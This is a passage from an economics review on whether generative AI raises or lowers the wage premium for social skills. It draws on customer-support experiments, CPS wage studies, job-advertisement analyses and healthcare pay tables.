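AI can also affect the premium by helping people with weak social skills. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents at a large software company, most of them in the Philippines. The company introduced an assistant built on GPT-3 during late 2020 and early 2021, and agents gained access at different times. The assistant suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. Its developer trained it on past chats, with extra weight on those of top performers, and trained it to favor replies that expressed empathy.

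With the assistant, agents resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average, and less skilled and less experienced agents resolved about 30 percent more. Agents with two months of experience who used the assistant did as well as unassisted agents with more than six months. The most skilled agents resolved no more problems than before, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. The weaker agents began to write more like the stronger ones.

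The agents also seem to have learned from the assistant. During outages, those who had used it for a few months still handled chats faster than they did before they had it, though outages were rare and the estimates are imprecise. If people can learn from the assistant how to calm a frustrated customer, that skill will become less scarce, even where employers later stop using AI.

Managers at the company estimated that bonuses made up 20 to 40 percent of agents' pay, so a smaller gap in output could reduce a gap in earnings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents earn $7 an hour plus $1.50 for each problem they solve. A weak agent solves 1.4 problems an hour and a strong one solves 2.6:

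Before AI: weak agent $9.10, strong agent $10.90, a gap of 20 percent  
After AI, if the weak agent solves 1.9 problems: $9.85 and $10.90, a gap of 11 percent

Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on individual wages, so they couldn't check whether this happened. The company might instead have raised its targets or hired cheaper beginners. Leigh (2026) argues in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* that wage gaps could narrow in this way while the owners of AI and other capital take a larger share of income.

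It's also unclear how much of the narrowing was in social skill, because the agents diagnosed software problems as well as dealing with people, and customer satisfaction didn't change on average. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a second experiment that better separates technical skill from social skill. For four weeks in early 2024, the Chinese online retailer Alibaba gave a randomly chosen half of 5,940 new agents an AI assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it.

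Agents used the suggestions in about a fifth of chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using them in every chat would raise customer ratings by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. But customers came back with the same problem within three days just as often, so the assistant improved how customers felt without solving more problems. The agents with the lowest ratings beforehand improved most. Among the top fifth of agents, ratings fell and repeat contacts rose. These agents also spent longer in other chats before returning to the customer, so Ni and colleagues suspect that the tool disrupted their routines.

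The ratings are the better evidence that AI narrows differences in how well people deal with customers, although customers may simply have liked faster answers. They are also the closest either experiment comes to measuring persuasion, which has no correct answer and depends on what the other person does next. With the assistant, agents sent a larger share of the messages, while customers wrote less and more often replied with a brief yes or OK. Customers may have found the agents more convincing, or just had less to explain. A doctor who wants a patient to keep taking a drug would need more than a good rating or a quick yes.

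Customer support is almost entirely conversation, so AI can't free up much time for more of it. If the skill gap between support workers shrinks, the wage premium for social skills in that job should shrink too.

### Knowing a particular person

Deming's forecast assumes that people are better than AI at getting to know particular individuals. On this view, AI should do best in customer service chats between strangers, because what it learned from millions of other customers applies to the next one. By contrast, when a law firm partner learns that a client says yes to end a phone call and then changes her mind, that knowledge applies only to that client.

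Deming notes that there are 35 trillion ways to know ten people. Ten people form 45 pairs, and since each pair may or may not get on, there are 2 to the power of 45, or roughly 35 trillion, possible patterns of friendship. But people don't work through all these patterns. In an experiment Deming cites, they inferred office politics from six short interactions. With so many possible patterns, understanding a group requires shortcuts, and AI might learn shortcuts too.

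He also cites 2024 results from experiments on working out what someone wants from how they move. People could infer which food truck a person preferred from their route through a parking lot, while GPT-4 struggled. When the task was to move so that someone else could guess the goal, people chose subtle signals and the AI almost never did. GPT-4 did better on other tests of the same general ability. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* reports that it performed at or slightly below the adult level when inferring what people in a story believe about one another's beliefs, and above it on the most deeply nested questions. None of these tests involves getting to know someone, so they are weak evidence for or against Deming's claim.

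A more direct test would give AI a record of a person and see whether it understood them better. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) comes closer to this by examining how a model's stored memory of a user changes its emotional reasoning, partly with a standard test about what other people feel. The right answers don't depend on who is asking, so if the memory changes an answer, the model is applying information about the user where it isn't relevant, a mistake a good family doctor avoids with a patient's history.

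There is better evidence that knowing particular people is valuable. Deming cites a 2021 study by Yiqun Chen, which found that fewer heart patients died when the doctors who performed the procedure had worked before with the doctors who provided the follow-up care. The doctors' general skill doesn't explain this benefit. AI could still reduce the advantage, without forming any relationship, if it passed on the information that doctors tend to leave out when they don't know each other.

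The human advantage may therefore come more from being present than from a special ability to learn about people. A lawyer who sits through a tense family meeting learns things that never get written in the file. If clients let an AI listen to their meetings and read their messages for years, it would have much of the same information. The advantage is also small where clients rarely see the same worker twice, as in many call centers and emergency rooms.

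Even if Deming is right, knowledge of particular people doesn't always raise pay. A nurse's knowledge of the doctors on her ward, like the British store managers' company-specific skills, is worth little to another employer. A professional whose clients would follow them to a new firm has much more bargaining power.

### Would clients pay for a human anyway?

Clients may want a human even when AI does the work equally well. To measure this, a researcher would have to offer clients both at known prices, tell them which was which, and keep the quality the same. The customer support experiments didn't offer customers that choice. Every customer was talking to a person, and only the agents could see the AI's suggestions. At Alibaba, customers first had to use a chatbot and could reach a human if it didn't solve their problem. Someone who asks for a person at that point may want a solution rather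 than human contact.

Research suggests that people's preference for human over automated advice varies. Ni and colleagues cite studies in which people gave up on an algorithm after minor mistakes, but accepted one more readily when they saw the task as objective or could adjust the output. In online medical consultations, people were more willing to use AI when it seemed smart and they could see how it worked. Resistance may therefore fade as AI improves, and last longest where clients think the answer depends on judgment, as in a custody dispute.

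Even if most clients prefer a person, that preference can also support very few jobs. Suppose AI advice costs $5 and the same advice from a person costs $65. All 100 clients would rather have the person, but 80 would pay only up to $20 extra and the other 20 up to $100. Only those 20 hire the person. If an insurer covered most of the cost and patients paid just $10 more for a person, all 100 would choose one. The insurer would then have a strong reason to steer them toward AI. In health care, patients' preferences may therefore matter less than what insurers and governments agree to pay for.

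Trust could make clients willing to pay more. When a contract can't cover everything that matters, it helps to deal with someone who wants to keep the relationship. Deming argues that social skills matter most in such long-term dealings, and cites experiments on trust between people who trade repeatedly. A divorcing client can't easily tell whether a lawyer is trying hard to settle, but knows that the lawyer's reputation depends on doing so. An AI company also has a reputation to protect, so clients might come to trust it in the same way.

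Legal responsibility is a stronger reason to keep a human involved. In both customer support studies, the agent decided what to send. Mistakes are much more serious in medicine. Lv and colleagues had the models sort people in distress into five risk levels. The best model was right in 72 percent of the English cases, and most models tended to overstate the danger when the signals conflicted. A clinic using such a model would still want a clinician to decide which patients needed urgent help.

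But someone can take responsibility without talking to the client. If the law requires a doctor to approve every AI consultation, a clinic may want the doctor who checks them fastest and most accurately, regardless of how that doctor treats patients in person. The rule would protect licensed doctors' pay without raising the return to social skill among them. Demand from clients who only want a human would have the same effect, because they would accept someone with mediocre social skills.

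## What have wages shown since 2022?

Wage data since ChatGPT's release don't yet show whether the social skills premium has risen or fallen. Economists have measured how pay has changed for graduates, beginners and people in AI-exposed jobs. Their findings narrow the possibilities, but no study appears to have measured how the pay of socially skilled people has changed compared with that of others.

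### The missing test

The missing study would repeat Deming's comparison of two generations with two changes. It would compare wages before and after November 2022, and it would ask whether the return to social skill changed more in jobs exposed to AI:

ln(wage) = a + b·social + g·(social × exposed) + p·(social × after) + d·(social × exposed × after) + the same four terms for cognitive skill + controls

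The variable *exposed* is 1 for workers in AI-exposed occupations, and *after* is 1 for wages earned since ChatGPT's release. The controls would include the worker's occupation and any overall change in the pay of exposed jobs. The table gives invented returns to a one-standard-deviation increase in social skill, in log points.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less exposed jobs | 3 | 4 | +1 |
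| Exposed jobs | 5 | 8 | +3 |

Here *b* is 3, the original return in less exposed jobs, and *g* is 2, the amount by which the original return was higher in exposed jobs. The return then rose by 1 in less exposed jobs, which is *p*, and by 3 in exposed jobs. The difference between those increases is *d*, which is 2.

Whether the premium rose and whether AI raised it are separate questions. If the return in exposed jobs had risen only from 5 to 5.5, the premium would have risen in both kinds of job, but *d* would be −0.5, suggesting that AI had held the premium back. Freund and Mann's projection implies a positive *d*, while Althoff and Reichardt's implies a negative one.

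Even a precise estimate of *d* would measure AI's effect only if the two returns would otherwise have changed by the same amount. It would also miss any effect on less exposed jobs. For instance, if displaced office workers moved into care work, any resulting change in the return among care workers would be part of *p*.

The main obstacle is data. Most evidence on recent US wages comes from the Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly government survey that doesn't measure personality. The NLSY surveys do, but each is small for this purpose and follows a single generation. Deming's sample of almost 78,000 wage observations was barely large enough for his simpler comparison. Splitting it into four groups instead of two would roughly double the standard error, so *d* would have to exceed about 3 log points to be distinguishable from chance. Matching Deming's precision would take around 310,000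 observations. Finland's conscription and tax records are large enough, but the published estimates from them stop in 2015.

### Returns to schooling and experience

The closest study is *Practice Makes Perfect*, by the economists Eduardo Levy Yeyati, Darío Judzik and Juan Ignacio Barbiero. It runs this test with years of schooling and years of work experience in place of social and cognitive skill in the equation above. It uses about 656,000 CPS wage records from January 2018 to June 2026 to compare the most exposed quarter of occupations, which includes software developers, financial managers and lawyers, with the least exposed quarter, which includes truck drivers, construction laborers and waiters.

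| Return to one more year of | Change in exposed jobs relative to less exposed ones, log points (standard error) |
|---|---|
| Schooling | −0.55 (0.19) |
| Experience, for someone with 3 years | +0.26 (0.10) |
| Experience, for someone with 15 years | no clear change |
| Experience, for someone with 25 years | −0.12 (0.04) |

Before ChatGPT's release, each year of schooling added 7.5 log points to pay in exposed jobs and 1.7 in less exposed ones. After its release, the first figure fell to 6.9 and the second did not change. Four extra years of school therefore raised pay by about 28 log points in exposed jobs, down from 30. Based on the experience estimates, the pay gap between workers with ten years of experience and those with three widened by about 1.4 log points.

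The three economists explain this by distinguishing codified knowledge, which people can write down and teach, from knowledge that comes from practice. AI makes codified knowledge easy to get, so workers who learned it at school have less of an advantage. Practical judgment becomes more valuable because there is more codified knowledge to apply it to. Some of what late-career workers learned on the job concerns methods that AI has made obsolete.

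The schooling result holds up in several checks. When the researchers pretended the shock came in January 2020, they found no effect (−0.02). When they replaced their exposure measure with the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, the fall was 0.42 log points. The rise in the return to early experience was much weaker with those ratings, so it may depend on which occupations count as exposed.

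Very high earners pose a more serious problem because the CPS doesn't disclose exact pay above a cap. More than a tenth of workers in exposed jobs earn more than that. The Census Bureau changed how it handles capped pay in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. When the researchers used the bureau's substitute figures for capped pay, the fall in the return to schooling shrank to 0.09 log points. They argue convincingly that these figures are misleading, because every capped worker gets the same figure in a given month, regardless of schooling. When they applied a single cap to all years, the fall was 0.53 log points. Still, the result depends on how researchers treat capped pay. A working paper by Absawy (2026), which also combines CPS data with AI exposure, reports a rising return to education.

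The timing is also odd if AI caused the decline. The largest fall, 0.91 log points, came in the first twelve months after ChatGPT's release, when few firms had reorganized work around it. If AI were the only cause, the effect should have grown as adoption spread.

The US college wage premium, a broader measure of what education pays, has fallen too. Marginal Revolution's blog post *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* reproduces the abstract of a paper by José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín. Using the CPS, they find that the premium fell from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026, after growing for four decades. If these are log differences, as is usual in this research, graduates went from earning 87 percent more than other workers to earning 78 percent more. According to the abstract, this is the first sustained fall in relative demand for graduates in a series that goes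 back to 1914.

Pay grew more slowly in exposed occupations, where graduates are more likely to work. By 2026, the difference between full and no exposure was −0.086. The authors attribute about 28 percent of the fall in the college premium to this pattern, but describe the link as noncausal. Even if AI caused that entire 28 percent, nearly three-quarters of the fall had other causes. The blogger who posted the abstract doubts that AI is driving the change at all.

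### Why less pay for schooling doesn't mean more for social skill

These results are consistent with a shift in pay from book learning to people skills, but equally consistent with a falling social skills premium, because graduates may have more of both. They know more than other people on average, and they may also be better at dealing with others, either because college teaches it or because sociable teenagers stay in education longer.

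Suppose that someone with one more year of schooling has 0.25 standard deviations more knowledge and 0.1 standard deviations more social skill (both numbers are invented). The return to that year is then 0.25 times the return to knowledge plus 0.1 times the return to social skill.

| | Return to knowledge | Return to social skill | Return to a year of schooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 28.0 | 5.0 | 7.50 |
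| After, if the social premium rises | 24.6 | 8.0 | 6.95 |
| After, if the social premium falls | 27.0 | 2.0 | 6.95 |

Both versions produce the fall of 0.55 log points that the CPS study found, so the missing test must include a separate measure of social skill to tell them apart.

The higher return to early experience is somewhat better evidence for a rising social premium, because much of what people learn in their first years at work is how to deal with others. The three economists' examples of practical knowledge include a caseworker who learns which clients need closer follow-up and a negotiator who learns to read a room. But they also include a surgeon who learns to feel when tissue tension is wrong, which isn't a social skill. An accountant with five years of experience may earn more than before because she is good with clients, or because she can spot an error in an AI-generated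 tax return.

The result for late careers fits the social explanation less well. People with 25 years of experience have had the most practice with clients and colleagues, but their return to another year of experience fell. People may learn most of their social skills early and mainly add technical routines later. The CPS has no data that would confirm this.

### Pay in exposed jobs

Other studies examine only whether pay fell in exposed occupations, regardless of workers' schooling or skills. Three American studies reach different conclusions. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) covers knowledge-intensive services such as finance, law and consulting, but not health care or teaching. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), written by two employees of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, covers 321 occupations across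 the economy. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million workers a month.

| Study | Measure of pay | Pay in exposed jobs, relative to less exposed ones |
|---|---|---|
| Azar and colleagues | Median hourly pay, 2025 | 4.9 percent lower |
| Azar and colleagues | Advertised pay, 2026 | 8.7 percent lower |
| Azar and colleagues | Starting pay, 2026 | 10.8 percent lower |
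| Edlich and Slok | Average pay, from 2023 to 2025 | 6.7 log points lower |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Base pay, up to June 2026 | little difference |

Azar and colleagues compare an occupation more exposed to AI than 90 percent of the others with one more exposed than only 10 percent. All the figures are relative to less exposed jobs after ChatGPT's release, so they don't mean that anyone took a pay cut.

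The two academic studies conflict less than they appear to in the table. Pay for new positions changes with the market sooner than pay for existing employees, and Azar and colleagues find their largest effects there. Their starting pay figures are partly estimates by the data company Revelio, but advertised pay, which they observe directly, fell nearly as much. The result for median pay is less certain because it depends on giving some occupations extra weight to make exposed and less exposed jobs more comparable. Without those weights, the average effect since 2022 falls from 4.6 percent to roughly 1 percent.

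The payroll study can miss changes in pay because ADP's base pay leaves out bonuses, commissions, overtime, equity and tips. These parts of pay most directly reward persuading a client to sign or making a customer happy. If AI had raised the return to selling, much of the increase could have come through commissions.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared pay for people who stayed with the same employer and for new hires. Among those who stayed, real base pay grew more slowly in jobs exposed to AI, at all ages. Among new hires, young people's starting pay had no clear relationship with exposure, and older people's rose slightly faster in exposed jobs. These differences are small compared with the gap in employment. By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs was 19 percent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed jobs. The researchers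 describe these patterns as early indicators and don't claim that AI caused them.

A Danish study also found little change in pay. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of chatbot use to administrative records and ruled out average effects on earnings of more than 1 percent, according to *Practice Makes Perfect*. The social skills premium could still have changed, because average pay can stay the same while some people gain and others lose.

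In the Apollo report, Edlich and Slok count an occupation as exposed if at least half of its tasks appear in Anthropic's usage data. Among service occupations, which include childcare workers, waiters and social workers, they find that pay in exposed jobs fell by 24 log points relative to others. This figure could easily be misread as a collapse in the value of dealing with people, and Edlich and Slok themselves advise caution. It rests on 239 observations, each of which is one occupation in one year. Over eleven years that is about 22 occupations, only some of which count as exposed, so one occupation whose pay fell for unrelated reasons could produce much of the result.

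### Junior staff and outside offers

Azar and colleagues found that by 2026, starting pay in jobs exposed to AI had fallen by 7.5 percent in junior positions and 3.2 percent in mid-level ones. The estimated fall in senior positions was 1.8 percent, which could be due to chance. A rising premium for social skills could produce this pattern, because senior people usually spend more of their time coordinating others and dealing with clients. A rising premium for technical judgment or senior staff's stronger bargaining position could also produce it.

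Rank seems to matter more than age. Within junior positions, people over 40 lost at least as much as people in their twenties. This helps reconcile the study with the CPS results, in which the return to experience fell late in the career. Someone with 25 years of experience who is still in a junior position would lower that return, while someone who became a manager might not have lost anything. Employers often choose managers partly for their social skills, so the pay gap between sociable and shy people may have widened through promotion. This is still a guess, because none of these datasets records who is sociable.

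Azar and colleagues also find that workers in exposed jobs have become less likely to move to another employer. The share who did so each year fell by 2.8 percentage points, more than a quarter of its earlier level. They estimate that pay now has less effect on people's decisions to leave, particularly in the most exposed jobs.

Under a standard formula, this lets employers keep more of what workers produce. In the most exposed fifth of jobs, the gap between the value of a worker's output and their pay would have risen from 9.7 to 17 percent of pay. For someone earning $30 an hour, the gap would have grown from about $2.90 to $5.10 an hour. Azar and colleagues present these figures as an illustration, because the formula leaves out factors such as bargaining and pay scales.

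Under these conditions, social skill could become more valuable to firms without raising people's pay. The Italian restaurant managers received so little of the extra profit they made partly because they lacked outside offers. If AI has made outside offers rarer in offices too, social skill could have become more productive there even if the wage premium has stayed flat.

### Care jobs and practical knowledge

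Many care jobs have low exposure scores, and young people's employment has held up in such jobs. In the payroll study, home health aides are in the least exposed fifth of occupations, nursing assistants in the next fifth and registered nurses in the middle fifth. Across these three fifths, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percent between November 2022 and June 2026. In the two most exposed fifths, it fell by about 11 percent.

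This isn't evidence that employers want more social skill, because the least exposed fifth also includes dishwashers, forklift drivers and packaging machine operators, whose jobs are safe from language models for reasons unrelated to social skill. Low exposure also doesn't guarantee high pay. Work that depends on cooperation can add jobs without a clear gain in wages, as Benzell and colleagues found for the years before 2016.

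The payroll data are also least reliable in this part of the economy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked them against a large Census Bureau survey for 2022 to 2024. In professional, information and financial services, both sources showed that young people's employment did much worse in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed. In education, health and public administration, the payroll data showed a small gap in the same direction, while the Census survey showed the most exposed jobs doing better by about 25 percentage points. Part of that difference may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey.

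Brynjolfsson and colleagues come closest to measuring social skill with an index of how much an occupation relies on knowledge from practice. The index includes resolving conflicts and coaching others, but also required work experience and mechanical knowledge. Occupations that score high on it have added more mid-career and senior workers, even after the researchers account for how many workers have degrees. That fits the idea that AI makes practical knowledge more valuable. But the finding is about employment, not pay, and the index can't separate demand for coaching from demand for mechanical knowledge.

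### The pandemic and other rival causes

All these studies compare the years before and after late 2022, when much besides AI was changing. Wage compression is the most important alternative explanation for changes in the social premium. After the pandemic, employers were short of staff, and pay rose particularly fast in low-wage jobs such as waiting tables. Azar and colleagues cite research by David Autor and others that found low-paid workers had become more willing to leave for better pay, putting pressure on employers to raise wages.

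Suppose that waiters' pay rises by 15 percent and accountants' pay by 8 percent, and that the 7-point gap comes from a shortage of waiters. Accountants are more exposed to AI, so comparing occupations by exposure would wrongly suggest that AI had reduced accountants' pay growth by 7 points. Waiters spend more of their day with customers, so comparing occupations by contact with people would wrongly suggest that social skill had gained value.

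Wage compression probably doesn't explain everything. If it were lowering the return to schooling throughout the economy, the return should also have fallen in less exposed jobs, but the CPS study found no change there. This is only modest evidence, because those jobs already paid so little for schooling. Azar and colleagues have stronger evidence. They compare people with the same broad job title in the same year and still find lower starting pay for those whose version of the job is more exposed. A shortage of waiters couldn't cause that difference. The gap in starting pay also kept growing until 2026, well after the worst shortages. But the gap in median pay narrowed from 6.7 percent in 2024 to 4.9 percent in 2025, which is harder to explain if AI is the cause and its use keeps spreading.

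Edlich and Slok's results are more vulnerable because they account for fixed differences between occupations and for general trends, but not for what happened in each industry. Edlich and Slok acknowledge that the pandemic's aftermath may have affected their estimates. The 28 percent in the college premium paper could also partly reflect wage compression, because the jobs with the lowest exposure are often low-paid.

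SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by Stanford economists, lists possible causes of weak hiring other than AI. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and two of the papers cited in the review found that hiring in occupations exposed to AI started to fall between those two events. Firms had also hired too many people during the pandemic, and remote work made it harder to train beginners. SIEPR concludes that AI is a more plausible cause of weak hiring from 2024 onwards than in 2022.

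In the payroll study, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic, and has since fallen by about 30. Roughly 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier boom, and AI is one possible explanation for the other 17.

Remote work is a particular problem for the missing test of AI's effect on the social premium, because it may change the value of social skills directly. A team that meets only on video may depend more on someone who explains things clearly, and less on someone who notices that a colleague looks unhappy. Office jobs that can be done from home also tend to be exposed to AI, so a study that found a change in the social premium in those jobs would have to separate the effect of AI from that of remote work. Azar and colleagues did this for average pay, and accounting for remote work made little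 difference to their results.

### What job advertisements ask for

Job advertisements respond faster than wages, and they often name the skills employers want. Many people expect employers to seek more social skill as AI takes over analysis. *How Generative AI Adoption Alters the Demand for Cognitive and Social Skills* cites the accounting and consulting firm PwC, among others, for this view. In the paper, Piyush Gulati and three colleagues tested it on seven million advertisements that 595 US public companies posted between 2022 and 2024.

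Researchers identified about 3,600 roles in which at least one advertisement mentioned a generative AI term, such as "ChatGPT" or "prompt engineering". They then compared these roles with others at the same companies, before and after ChatGPT's release. Social skills usually make up about 3.3 percent of the skills listed in an advertisement. In the AI roles, that share fell by 0.11 percentage points relative to other roles, or 3.4 percent of its usual level. The share for cognitive skills didn't clearly change.

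The share of social skills rose in both groups over the period, but it rose less in the roles that used AI, so "fell" here means fell relative to the other roles. In terms of the missing test, this resembles a positive *p* and a negative *d*, although it concerns demand, not pay. The result is also small and depends on five keywords: communication, collaboration, negotiation, presentation and teamwork. An employer who wants a nurse with a calm manner, or who takes good manners for granted, may use none of them.

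The change occurred because the AI roles added administrative skills, not because they dropped social ones. The additions were mostly in jobs outside finance, human resources and law, and among people who weren't managers. Gulati and colleagues infer that employees now use AI for tasks they used to take to a specialist. For example, a sales representative who checks a standard contract with AI no longer has to explain the deal to someone in the legal department.

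If they are right, AI is removing some of the handovers that make social skill valuable in Deming's model. That would reduce the value of skill with colleagues but not of skill with clients, since a sales representative still has to persuade the customer. The advertisements don't show directly whether people consult specialists less, so this explanation is an inference.

Demand for a skill can also grow without raising pay for it. If employers want 10 percent more people who are good at teamwork and the number of such people grows by 10 percent, employers can fill the jobs at the old wage. Job advertisements show demand but not the supply of workers. A company can also add "excellent communicator" to every advertisement at no cost, without intending to pay more for the skill.

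### Pay for AI skills is something else

Reports of large rewards for new skills since 2022 usually concern AI skills. *Pay and Beyond* (2025) finds that the share of US job advertisements listing AI skills rose from about 1 percent before ChatGPT to nearly 3.5 percent by the end of 2025. The advertised pay premium for those skills was nearly 30 percent after adjustment for industry, education, experience, state and date.

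Much of that premium probably reflects which jobs and firms ask for AI skills. Azar and colleagues compared new hires in the same occupation, company and city, and found that those who listed generative AI skills on their professional profiles had starting pay 8 to 9 percent higher than those who didn't. Some of this smaller gap may exist because able people are quicker to learn and advertise new skills. Starting pay was lower where a larger share of colleagues had these skills, so the individual advantage doesn't mean that learning AI raises pay for everyone.

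The premiums for AI skills and social skills could overlap. People who lead human teams well also tend to lead AI agents well, so an employer who pays extra for someone who can direct AI agents may be paying partly for a social skill. But the AI skills in these studies also include programming and building AI systems, which many people do well without strong social skills. To separate the two premiums, researchers would need a measure of the same workers' social skills, which neither job advertisements nor professional profiles provide.

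## What do wages show for healthcare workers?

US wage data give little sign of a rising premium for social skills in healthcare, although one ought to be visible there because most healthcare jobs combine expert knowledge with patient contact. Within care work, occupations that need more social skill pay only slightly more than others, and since 2019 pay hasn't grown consistently faster in healthcare jobs with more patient contact. But public fees, licenses and shortages affect healthcare pay so strongly that they could hide a premium or make one appear to exist.

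### Social skill in care work and business services

*Revisiting Occupational Segregation and the Valuation of Women's Work* (Liepmann and Hegewisch, 2025) estimates how much more occupations pay when they need more social skill, and whether this premium differs between sectors. It uses about 573,000 wage records from the CPS for 2015 to 2024, covering employees aged 25 to 64. The paper defines the care sector as health, education and social assistance. The two largest occupations in that sector are schoolteachers and registered nurses. The paper compares the care sector with business services, which include finance, professional services and public administration, because workers in the two sectors have similar levels of education.

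Their social skill score for each occupation uses the same four O\*NET skills as Deming's. They multiplied the importance of each skill by the level the job requires, which gives a scale from 0 to 10. Machinists score about 0.5 and social workers about 4.6. They then fitted one equation with a separate return for each sector:

ln(wage) = a + b₁·(social × care) + b₂·(social × business) + b₃·(social × other services) + b₄·(social × non-services) + c·cognitive + m·manual + controls

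Here *wage* is annual pay, and each sector variable is 1 for workers in that sector and 0 for everyone else. The cognitive and manual scores also describe occupations. The controls are sector, education, age, sex, race, working hours, weeks worked, location and year.

| Sector | Extra annual pay for one standard deviation more social skill | Approximate 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Care services | 2.3 percent | −3 to 8 percent |
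| Business services | 5.8 percent | 2 to 10 percent |
| Other services, such as retail | 2.4 percent | −1 to 6 percent |
| Non-services, such as manufacturing | 4.8 percent | 0 to 10 percent |

The ranges follow from the published standard errors. The return in care could be zero or as high as in business services. If the two estimates were independent, the gap between them would be about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Liepmann and Hegewisch (2026), a later version of the paper, has the same headline figures.

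The return to social skills is lower in care than in business services for men, for women and at every level of education. This consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the same occupations, with the same scores, appear in each group, so a few unusual occupations could produce the gap in all of them. When Liepmann and Hegewisch grouped people by occupation instead of sector, managers had a clear return to social skills and care occupations had almost none. They also found no return in business and financial occupations, which they call surprising. The premium in business services may therefore go mainly to managers.

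These estimates compare occupations, so they don't show whether a nurse with better social skills earns more than others on the same ward. They also treat everyone with at least four years of college as equally educated, including nurses with bachelor's degrees and surgeons. The cognitive score accounts for some of the difference in their training, but probably not all of it.

These results also can't show a trend, because Liepmann and Hegewisch combined ten years of data into one estimate. A return that rose from 0 to 5 percent over the decade could give the same average as one that fell from 5 percent to 0. The survey covers pay in the previous calendar year, so even the 2024 survey covers pay from 2023, the only full year in the data after ChatGPT's release.

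### Why care work might reward social skill less

Care workers earn less than people with similar qualifications elsewhere. They earned an average of $62,170 a year in Liepmann and Hegewisch's data, compared with $83,260 in business services (both in 2023 dollars). Holding education, hours and other traits constant reduces the gap from 25 to 16 percent. Researchers such as Paula England and Nancy Folbre have studied this care pay penalty since the 1990s. One explanation is that employers and the public undervalue work that women have traditionally done at home without pay.

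Three-quarters of care workers are women, and jobs with a higher share of women tend to pay less. Liepmann and Hegewisch estimate that pay is about 11 percent lower in an occupation where 75 percent of workers are women than in one where 25 percent are. The penalty is almost the same for men and women, so employers paying individual women less doesn't fully explain it.

Liepmann and Hegewisch argue that care workers might also get less for their social skills because care is partly a public good. People can benefit from a public good without paying for it or leaving less for others, so markets provide too little of it. A nursing aide who stops an infection from spreading protects people she never meets, and good care for someone with dementia may let a relative return to paid work, but the aide's employer can't charge any of these people for the benefit.

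The public-good argument applies to benefits that spill over to people who don't pay, not to care itself, since no two patients can have the same hour of a nurse's time. Spillovers would have to account for 60 percent of social skill's value in care to reduce the return from 5.8 to 2.3 percent, assuming that social skill is equally productive in both sectors and that spillovers are the only difference. That share is plausible for infection control but much less so for physical therapy after a knee operation, where most of the benefit goes to the patient.

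Spillovers also explain low pay in care better than they explain a low return to social skill. If every care worker's output benefited outsiders to the same extent, all of them would earn less, but the percentage pay gap between more and less social occupations could stay the same. For spillovers to lower the return to social skill, social skill would have to produce more of them than other skills do. The return was also just as low in other services, where this explanation is much less likely because a shop assistant's social skills, for example, mostly benefit the shop and its customers.

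Liepmann and Hegewisch discuss several other explanations:

- **Quality that is hard to see.** Employers and insurers can't easily measure whether a patient feels calmer or understands a treatment, so they have little reason to pay for it.
- **Motivated workers.** People who want to care for others may accept lower pay.
- **Few employers.** A nurse in a town with one hospital can't use a rival's offer to ask for a raise.

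Employer power should hold down the return to every skill, but the return to cognitive skill was about the same in care (20.3 percent per standard deviation) as in business services (19.0 percent). The lower return to social skill in care is therefore more likely to come from something specific to that skill, such as how hard it is to measure or how many people enjoy using it. This evidence isn't decisive, because the cognitive score may partly capture medical degrees and licenses, which limit competition among workers regardless of how employers value them.

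Public funding also remains a possible cause. Liepmann and Hegewisch found almost the same returns when they accounted for whether a person works in the public sector. But a private hospital may get much of its income from public insurance, so a worker's sector is a poor guide to who funds their wages. A better test would compare clinics that charge patients directly with clinics that depend on fixed public fees. If fixed fees are the cause, social skills should raise wages more in the clinics that charge patients directly.

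Who chooses care work could also affect the measured return to social skills. For example, if sociable nurses with good business sense often left to sell medical devices, the sociable nurses who remained would be less commercially minded, and the return to social skills in nursing would look low even if employers valued them. Data that follow people between sectors could reveal this, but the CPS data in this study describe different people at one point in time.

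### Pay growth since 2019

Occupational wage tables give less detail about workers but show changes over time. The next table compares mean annual pay in May 2019 and May 2025. The 2019 figures come from the Department of Labor, except the average for all occupations, which comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2020). The 2025 figures come from the Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026).

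| Occupation | May 2019 | May 2025 | Growth (percent) | Relative wage growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians and surgeons\* | $210,720 | $282,610 | 34.1 | +3.7 |
| Registered nurses | $77,460 | $101,420 | 30.9 | +0.5 |
| Therapists | $80,850 | $98,440 | 21.8 | −8.7 |
| Home health and personal care aides | $26,440 | $36,120 | 36.6 | +6.2 |
| Clinical laboratory technologists and technicians | $54,780 | $67,350 | 22.9 | −7.5 |
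| Medical records specialists and some other technicians\* | $46,590 | $58,530 | 25.6 | −4.8 |
| Medical transcriptionists | $35,210 | $41,710 | 18.5 | −12.0 |
| All occupations | $53,490 | $69,770 | 30.4 | 0 |

Rows with an asterisk contain averages weighted by employment, because the 2019 table combines occupations that the 2025 table lists separately. Medical records specialists make up about half of their group in 2025.

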